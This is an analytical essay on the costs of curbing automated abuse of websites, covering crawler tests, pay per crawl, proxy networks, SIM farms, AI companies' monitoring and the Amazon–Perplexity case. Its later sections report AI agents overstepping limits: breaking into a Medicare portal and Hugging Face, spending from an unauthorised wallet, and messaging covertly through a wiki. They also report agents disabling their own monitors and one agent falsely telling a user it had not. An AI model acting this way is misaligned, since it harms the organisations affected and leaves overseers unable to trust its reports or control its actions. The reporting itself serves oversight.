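Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, or nearly six minutes of computing per email, which leaves a margin of only about 4. Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On the day they examined, between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers sent more than the margins allowed. When they measured by the hour, they found that the scheme would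 have inconvenienced between 5% and 13%, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending email.

Adam Back, who invented hashcash, objected that the paper had left out a version in which senders do the computational work only when writing to someone for the first time. The reply in Laurie (2004), *Proof-of-work analysis*, was that the paper tested proof of work alone and that such exceptions would bring "lots of complications". CircleID describes a later proposal to require less work from computers with a good record of sending email, which would spare most honest senders. It also reports that Dwork agreed hijacked computers had made proof of work unusable for email.

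Small websites now use proof of work against AI crawlers, often through Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025. Before showing a page, Anubis has the visitor's browser find a hash that starts with enough zeros, which by default takes about 65,000 tries. A person usually waits a second or two, and a cookie then lets the browser skip the check for a week.

A test that requires computation should work better against crawlers than against email spam. A single page is worth very little to a crawler, so even a small amount of computation might deter it. People also visit few new websites in a day, while a crawler may visit thousands. But a crawler that keeps its cookies, like a person's browser, has to pass the test only once per website. A computer that makes two million tries a second can pass it on 10,000 websites in under six minutes.

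Requiring a visitor's computer to complete a test for every page wouldn't help much. If an hour of processor time costs 3.6 cents, a second costs a thousandth of a cent, and a one-second test per page adds $10 to the cost of fetching a million pages. Raising this to $1,000 would take 100 seconds of computing per page, and few people would wait that long to read one.

Anubis keeps out many crawlers, but mainly those that don't use a real browser, and their operators can switch to one. Codeberg, a non-profit website that hosts software projects, reported in August 2025 that AI crawlers had started passing its Anubis tests. Proof of work may still keep a small server from crashing, since the server can put off demanding tasks, such as searching a database, until the visitor's computer has completed the test.

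### Paying to crawl

In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which charges crawlers money to access web pages. The website's owner sets a price per request. A crawler that asks for a page without offering to pay gets the error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. If its operator has agreed to pay, the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the website. Crawlers identify themselves with the kind of signature described in the previous section, so nobody can run up charges in another company's name.

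An operator has little reason to pay a website for a page if he can get it for less by disguising his bot. If the text of a page is 100 kilobytes, a gigabyte of traffic through a household connection, at $4, carries 10,000 pages at 0.04 cents each. A website's charge of one cent a page would be 25 times as much. An agent that loads the whole page in a browser, with images, might use 2.5 megabytes, and the connection would then also cost about one cent a page. Disguise carries legal risks, and a well-known AI company could lose its verified status with Cloudflare, so pay per crawl may work on such companies at prices that other operators would refuse to pay.

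Companies that help customers collect data from websites are doing well. Five of the largest data-scraping brands now belong to one $3.6 billion company, which says AI agents have quadrupled demand (Amir, 2026, *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands*).

Charges could also cost honest users more than they expect. Matthew Prince imagined a shopping agent that checks 5,000 shops for a camera. At one cent a page, that search would cost $50, perhaps more than it saves. The user would need to limit what the agent spends on browsing as well as on buying.

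### Limits, deposits and delays

Limits on new accounts can make abuse expensive without affecting most people. Suppose a fake account costs 55 cents, its operator can sell each comment for five cents, and a forum lets new members post five comments a day. If moderators close the account after two days, the operator has paid at least 5.5 cents per comment and lost money. Few honest newcomers want to post more than five comments on their first day.

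A refundable deposit can also cost abusers more than it costs honest users. If a platform takes a deposit of *D* and keeps it when it closes an account for abuse, an abuser loses *dD* on average and an honest user loses *fD*, where *d* and *f* are the shares of abusive and honest accounts that the platform closes. With a $5 deposit, *d* = 95% and *f* = 1%, an abuser loses $4.75 per account and an honest user loses 5 cents. That would wipe out the comment seller's profit but barely reduce the tout's. If *f* rises to 10%, honest users lose 50 cents on average, because one in ten loses the whole $5. The platform also gains from every account it closes, so someone else should hold the money.

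Many platforms make new accounts wait before they can do certain things, and account prices suggest how much this costs abusers. The shop in DomainTools' survey that sells new X accounts for $9 charges $20 for old ones. Sellers open accounts in bulk and leave them unused for months, so a long wait ties up their money but takes little work. But a month's wait is as bad as a ban for an honest person who has just joined a forum to ask an urgent question.

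### Cutting off household connections

Governments and companies can also raise costs by acting against a chokepoint, a service that many abusers need and few companies supply. Banks were once a chokepoint for email spam. Residential proxy networks, which resell household internet connections, are an obvious target because they make a bot in a data centre appear to be connecting from a home.

Some households knowingly let proxy services use their connections, through apps that offer a reward or a little money for unused bandwidth (Corrons and Rubín, 2026, *Your IP, Their Traffic*). Many others don't know, because the software came with a cheap TV streaming box or a free app. A report by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an American campaign group, estimated that proxy services use about 20 million US connections (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*).

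On July 2, 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of web domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that security companies had linked NetNut to at least two million devices, many of them TV boxes, whose owners had given little or no consent. Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. In one week in June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using connections it suspected were NetNut's. Google also disabled accounts and apps that NetNut relied on, and estimated that the operation had cut the number of devices available to NetNut by millions.

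A similar operation six months earlier suggests this may not last. In January, Google took legal action against IPIDEA, NetNut's largest competitor, and removed millions of devices from its network, though CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* noted that parts of the network survived. Many customers then moved to NetNut, according to Benjamin Brundage, whose company tracks proxy services. IPIDEA started buying capacity from its competitors and reselling it. Google Cloud concluded that it would have to act against several connected suppliers to have a lasting effect.

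Competitors also tried to win NetNut's customers. Five days after the seizure, an advertisement on China.com (2026) offered them a replacement called NexIP from about $0.80 per gigabyte, and claimed its addresses came from internet providers rather than infected devices. Oxylabs advertises more than 175 million addresses. Such totals may include addresses that were available only briefly, but they suggest the loss of two million devices did not cause a shortage. However, when several brands resell the same remaining devices, each address carries more traffic, which should make that address easier for websites to spot.

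Device makers may be able to do more lasting damage to proxy networks, because they control which apps people can install. Samsung and LG both banned proxy software from their smart TV app stores in 2026, after researchers found it in many apps (Whittaker, 2026, *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*). The bans don't cover unbranded TV boxes, which run unofficial versions of Android.

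These networks also have honest customers, such as consumer groups that compare a shop's prices in different towns. One corporate security chief told Whittaker that such uses don't justify the harm. That seems right for connections taken without consent, but the claim is harder to defend for a network whose members know what they have agreed to and get paid for it.

### Raiding SIM farms

The phone codes in the table come from SIM farms, which are racks of devices holding hundreds or thousands of SIM cards. Software collects each code and passes it to the customer. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, says one card can be used on hundreds of platforms, so a $5 card that verifies one account on each of 200 platforms costs 2.5 cents per account. Some vendors use cheaper virtual numbers, but many platforms now recognise and refuse them.

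In October 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that it had broken up one such business in Operation SIMCARTEL. Police carried out 26 raids, arrested seven people and seized 1,200 devices with more than 40,000 active SIM cards. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) adds that police froze more than €700,000 in bank accounts and cryptocurrency. If the network did support 49 million accounts, it must have used each card many times or replaced its cards often.

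Verification codes remained on sale after the raids. SMS-Activate, one of four vendors whose prices the Cambridge researchers used, closed in December 2025, but nobody has shown that the raids caused this. Its customers had plenty of alternatives, judging by Doğan's *I Tested 8 SMS Verification Services After SMS-Activate Shut Down*, although the post appeared on a competing service's website. The prices in the table stop three months before the raids, so they cannot show whether codes became more expensive.

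A change in Russian law had a clearer effect. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. They kept selling numbers from other countries, and some still did so from Russia. A national law can therefore make that country's numbers scarce, which matters on WhatsApp, but it does little for platforms that accept numbers from anywhere. Britain is banning SIM farms, and Ofcom, its communications regulator, has timed new rules for mobile operators to take effect with the ban.

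### Who ends up paying

Tests that require computing time are hardest on people with old devices. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that a problem that took ten seconds on a fast computer in 2004 might take an hour or more on a handheld one. The gap between today's phones is smaller, but a test that takes one second on a new phone can still take several on a cheap one and drain its battery. Strict rules on SIM cards hurt people who have no photo ID or share a phone with their family. Whittaker warns that websites may treat households that unknowingly host a proxy as suspicious, or that their internet provider may cut them off until they fix the problem.

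Charges for crawling could favour the largest AI companies over everyone else who reads the web in bulk. At a tenth of a cent per page, a historian studying two million pages would owe $2,000, and an archive preserving a billion would owe $1 million. An AI company could easily afford either. Websites could let archives and researchers in free, and signed requests would help websites recognise them, but each website would have to decide whom to exempt. Small websites would not earn much. A blog that gets 20,000 crawler requests a month would receive at most $20 a month, and nothing from disguised crawlers.

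Large platforms could afford to do much more against fake accounts, but it isn't always in their interest. DomainTools argues that product teams resist stricter sign-up checks because these slow user growth, and that they usually prevail over the company's anti-fraud staff. It wants American regulators to penalise companies that advertise growth inflated by fake accounts. Such fines would make platforms pay for letting the accounts in, without adding a charge for honest users.

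## What can AI companies stop at the source?

AI companies can stop some abuse that websites cannot, because they have access to the instructions an agent is following. But the companies' own reports from 2026 show that they often notice abuse weeks or months late. They also have almost no control over open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

When a model runs on its maker's servers, the AI company receives far more than the completed form that the airline gets. It receives the traveller's goal, each page the agent opens, and the model's written reasoning and next action, and it knows which account is paying. If the agent starts opening a second airline account to claim a discount, the company can see from its records that the traveller never asked for one. The company knows much less about what happens afterwards. If its model writes a positive hotel review, the company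 cannot tell whether a guest or a fraudster will post it.

### Refusing, and asking first

AI companies train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of them and rewarding it for turning them down. Refusal works immediately, on every account, and needs no staff. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation. It can easily refuse "Write 500 reviews of a hotel I have never visited", but a bot operator can instead send "Write a short review from a guest who liked the breakfast" from 500 accounts, and the model has no reason to refuse a request that a real guest might make. Stricter training would also make the model refuse some honest users, such as security staff who need to test their own login page.

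Asking for confirmation protects a user from an agent that exceeds its instructions. The agent stops before it pays, sends a message or deletes something, and continues only if the user agrees. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, recommends human approval for consequential actions. If the traveller's agent finds nothing under £150 and proposes a £190 fare, she can say no. Confirmation doesn't stop a tout, who will approve whatever his agent proposes. And if an agent asks at each of 30 steps, most people will soon press "yes" without reading. The company therefore has to decide which steps are consequential enough to need approval, and opening a free account may not be one of them.

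### Spotting a campaign from its pieces

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses classifiers to check requests and the model's answers, before or after the user receives them, and other software to summarise large numbers of conversations so that staff can look for patterns. Investigators then study suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. Some of their leads come from other companies and public sources.

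AI companies need the investigators because abuse is rare. Even a small false-alarm rate can therefore mean that most of the people flagged are honest, as with websites' bot detectors. A company that banned people on a flag alone could ban mostly honest users.

An operator can make monitoring harder by dividing a campaign into tasks that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an espionage campaign against about fifty organisations by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, some of which kept running while their owners were away. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule, including public American military and government web pages. Someone who saw only that part might take it for ordinary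 research. The group also kept target lists and standing instructions from one session to the next, and records like these can help investigators connect the parts.

Connecting the parts of an operation is much harder when they run on different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that abusers may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos, apparently for other companies' models to carry out. OpenAI could read the instructions but had no record of the finished videos. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities. This partly makes up for the problem, but usually only after one company has noticed something.

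### Bans, stolen keys and customer checks

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total includes accounts banned for breaches of its terms that aren't crimes, such as using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Bans also don't always keep people out. OpenAI had already disrupted the Russian operation described in its 2025 report.

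How much a ban achieves depends mostly on how soon it comes. If an operator works for *T* days before losing access and needs *R* days to get it back, he is at work for a share

*T* / (*T* + *R*)

of the time. With three weeks of access and one day to replace it, he works 95% of the time. If the company cut him off after two hours, he would work 8% of the time.

An API key is a long password that lets a customer's software use a model, and criminals can use a stolen one for weeks. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a company, stole its key and used it for about three weeks. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month. Thieves get the computing free, and their activity appears under the victim's name. Banning the account would also cut off an honest customer,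 so the AI company has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's.

Stolen keys also get around customer checks, since the real customer has already passed them. If an operator has to open his own account, checking his identity or company makes it harder for him to return after a ban. Companies can also reserve their most capable models for customers they have vetted. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Yet the same group had built what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", which used household internet connections, CAPTCHA-solving services and automated identity checks to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The group also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks on its behalf. AI companies that rely on such checks should expect the same kinds of fraud.

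Anthropic found only one of the reported cases of misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone illicitly used Claude's answers to train another model. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards may well be part of why Anthropic found so little misuse, but restricted access probably helped too, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

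### OpenAI's own agents

A company ought to be able to control agents best when it runs them itself, because it has all the records, needs nobody's permission to stop the agents and has no customer to identify. Yet in 2026 OpenAI was slow to find out what agents it ran itself were doing.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, on June 26, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September. In both cases, OpenAI's records of the model's written reasoning included the question of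 whether the action was allowed, but nobody acted on this warning in time.

In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the agent's work marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, suspects that similar grading rewarded cheating in earlier training, making it more likely. OpenAI has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity.

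The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. On June 19, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed the agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

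The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Even instant detection by an AI company would help little if the warning went to an inbox that staff check once a day.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the company apologised for the breach and its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's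 Medicare breach* (2026).

Outsiders sometimes noticed agents misbehaving before the company running them did. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this behaviour was. In another case, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki over about two months, using it as a private message board (Fortune, 2026). About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI,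 so the operator was easy to identify once someone looked.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also suggests why agents exceed their instructions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get an answer. An agent told to find a fare under £150 when none exists faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A company can reduce the risk by training its models to stop and report that a task looks impossible.

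Nobody knows how complete the published list of incidents is. OpenAI said the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). METR, which tests AI models, keeps its own list and cannot rule out that companies missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. The European Commission is assessing their answers to its questions and could open formal investigations in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the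 Commission could regulate the agents a company sells but not those it tests internally, such as the ones that caused these incidents.

### Switching an agent off

A company can stop an agent by refusing to run the model for it. The scaffolding in the traveller's browser then has no next action to carry out. This takes seconds and works on any website, even one that hasn't noticed the agent. But it doesn't cancel a booking the agent has already made or recover data it has already copied. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 steps in an hour, so an alarm that goes off an hour late may come after the harm is done. OpenAI's monitoring for developers reviews an agent's actions but doesn't hold each one for approval, so some harmful steps may be complete before the monitoring stops the conversation.

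Stopping one agent is easy, but shutting down a whole model would interrupt every customer who depends on it. Companies can pause their own research more easily. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the files of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

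A company can stop an agent only if someone knows there is a reason to, and agents have interfered with the monitoring that would alert them. On October 3, an OpenAI agent repairing some software turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a case discovered three days later, another agent removed its monitor while moving a program and then falsely told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

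OpenAI is trying to make its monitoring harder to disable. Whatever the agents' reason for disabling it, the obvious remedy is to run the monitor somewhere the agent has no permission to change. A company can do this on its own servers but not on a customer's laptop, although it can still check the requests the laptop sends to the model.

### Models that anyone can run

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it privately, its maker has no account to ban, no logs to read, and no way to switch the model off. The user can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

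A company can still decide what its model learns before release. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Moonshot published the model's files in November, and anyone who has them can try to teach the model the removed material.

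Open-weight models are now some months behind the strongest closed ones. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest among open-weight models in an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If so, people will soon be able to use open models to do whatever OpenAI prevents its customers from doing with a model that capable.

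AI companies sometimes learn about abuse of an open model by luck. In 2025, OpenAI reported an apparently Chinese surveillance tool meant to monitor criticism of China on Western social media. Its developer had used OpenAI's technology to fix the code, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page, but the tool probably ran on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI might not have learned of the tool if the developer had also used an open model to fix the code. Even then, OpenAI could only stop helping with the code, not turn off the tool.

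Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Those companies can keep logs and close accounts, which restores some control. But there are many such companies, in many countries, and smaller models can run on an ordinary computer without their help.

### Does control at the source bind only the compliant?

Supporters of these controls argue that they cover most agent use and gain time. The first claim is plausible, since most people will get their agents from a few large companies. Even an open-source agent often depends on a closed model. When Fayolle and colleagues used OpenClaw to get past websites' defences, it was running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic could have cut off its access. A new safeguard at a few companies could therefore affect more agents than the same safeguard on a million websites.

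Critics reply that the controls stop only people who comply, because everyone else can steal a key, switch companies or download a model. Anthropic's report gives some reason to doubt this. Criminals went to great trouble to steal access to Claude when they could have downloaded other models for free, and one group sold customers a cheap "Claude" that was secretly a different model. The criminals wanted free computing and someone else's name on their activity, but the demand for Claude also suggests that closed models were better for their purposes, in which case refusals and bans would hinder them.

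The critics' argument is much stronger for bulk abuse, which doesn't need the best model. On the website tasks in the first section, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 47% of the time and Moonshot's older Kimi K3 28%. If creating a fake account were about as hard, an operator would need an average of 2.1 attempts per account with Opus and 3.6 with Kimi. Even at the roughly 55 cents per attempt estimated in the previous section, using Kimi would add only about 80 cents per account, which would matter little to a ticket tout.

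The value of the extra months depends on the kind of abuse. If AI companies keep strong hacking models under their control for another six months, website owners can use the time to find and repair security flaws, and those repairs last. A forum gains much less from six months without a better model for writing fake comments, because it has no comparable flaw to repair and the comments will come anyway.

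## May a website refuse an agent that acts for its user?

In the United States, a website may refuse a customer's AI agent, but it might not be able to use anti-hacking law against the company that made the agent. The leading case is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop for its users. On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, decided that Amazon would probably lose its anti-hacking claims because the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. The decision does not give agents a right to enter, so Amazon can still try to block them, and it can sue on other grounds.

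### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When the traveller asks the Assistant to buy a suitcase, Comet requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a certain suitcase. The Assistant clicks, and Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers therefore direct the agent's steps without contacting Amazon's servers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon receives the requests from its customer's computer, through her account.

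Amazon wanted Comet's user-agent string to show when the Assistant was active, but Perplexity declined. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes this as the core of the dispute and notes that Amazon said the disclosure would let it block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had the same reason to withhold it as any operator whose bot is blocked when it identifies itself.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity agreed in late 2024 to Amazon's request to stop using agents in Amazon's store, but started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025.

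### What anti-hacking law prohibits

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Protected computers include any used in interstate commerce, so almost every website runs on one.

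Courts have been reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) more narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the CFAA by looking at information they're allowed to see, even if they do so for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages isn't access without authorisation.

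But Amazon had a precedent that seemed to fit, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had collected its users' Facebook data and sent messages through their accounts, with their permission. The Ninth Circuit held that it broke the CFAA by carrying on after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

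On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied this reasoning to Comet and found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. The appeals court suspended the order about a week later.

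### Why the appeals court disagreed

At the hearing in June, the appeals judges challenged Perplexity's comparison between prompting Comet and using the search functions of Safari or Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). They still ruled for Perplexity in August.

The judges began with the word "access", which in *Van Buren* meant entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and the judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers.

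They distinguished *Power Ventures* on two grounds. Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. The earlier court had also focused on whether Power was authorised, and had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Comet's visits were a form of hacking, a customer who asked it to buy a suitcase might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to make such customers criminals.

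The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for that. They also thought an injunction would give customers less choice and hold back a "nascent technology" for no good reason.

The weakest step in the argument is from "the Assistant is a tool" to "the user is the one using it". Perplexity also uses the Assistant, in the sense that its servers choose the clicks. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, made a similar objection in supporting Amazon's request for a rehearing. It said the judges had disregarded evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator must answer for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against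 Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges had a reasonable reply, which is that the user decides whether the agent goes to Amazon and what it should do there. But that reply gets weaker as users give vaguer instructions.

### Agents the ruling may not cover

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only whether to keep the injunction while the case continues, and their decision concerns the Assistant as the evidence showed it working.

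An agent that runs in a browser on its maker's servers would contact Amazon directly. Even if the traveller gave it the same instruction and got the same suitcase, a court could find that the agent's maker had accessed Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise AI companies to avoid such direct connections. If companies follow this advice, more agents will run on their users' own computers, where websites have the most difficulty telling them from people. The ruling may therefore unintentionally make agents harder to detect.

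Agents that act without direction are a different problem. If the agent opens a second account to claim a discount, possibly nobody has broken the CFAA, because the traveller didn't intend it, the agent isn't a person, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning its maker may not have accessed the airline's computers. Cooley's lawyers note that makers of more autonomous agents could still be liable. The ruling offers even less protection to a company whose agent has no user, as when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal during a research task.

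The ruling could also help people who supply software to ticket touts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a company called RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their purchases through many network addresses. Goldman wonders whether Ticketmaster would now have to sue the brokers instead. He suggests that courts could reconcile the cases by looking closely at how much the software's supplier does for its customers. That would be fairer, but companies would find it hard to predict the result.

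### What a website can still do

A website can block agents by technical means, and the August decision does not oblige Amazon to serve Comet. Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon had already added OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetcher to the bots it disallows in its robots.txt file. But robots.txt is only a request, and to enforce a block Amazon has to recognise the agent.

Amazon can also rely on its contract with customers. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon may still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". It could close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, but it would also lose her orders. Suing Perplexity under the contract is harder. Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users, not to the companies that make the agents, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.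 Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to the terms, or bring a related claim, such as that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break them.

A website can win a contract claim even when its anti-hacking claim fails. After hiQ won its argument about public data, LinkedIn showed that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

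Other claims are less promising. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's property. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that sending unwanted messages to a company's computers isn't enough unless it damages the computers or impairs how they work, and one agent buying a suitcase does neither. Trademark law could help if Perplexity implied that Amazon had approved Comet, but not if it truthfully said that Comet can shop on Amazon. If an agent gets past a technical barrier, a website might also try the part of US copyright law that forbids circumventing such barriers.

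Amazon is trying several of these options. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter. The court refused on September 10. Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

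On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Amazon is now relying on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It could still revive the hacking claim if it showed that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, since the August decision depended on there having been no direct contact.

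### The user's tool and the shop's costs

Supporters of Perplexity see an agent as one more tool for using the web. Nobody needs Amazon's permission to visit its site with Firefox instead of Chrome, or with a screen reader that reads the page aloud. The EFF and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute separately asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to their *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

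Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. In May 2026 it put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its search bar (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars of advertising might be at stake, because an agent doesn't look at advertisements as a person does. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon's other concerns may still be valid, but its interest in advertising is a good reason not to let it alone decide which agents are safe.

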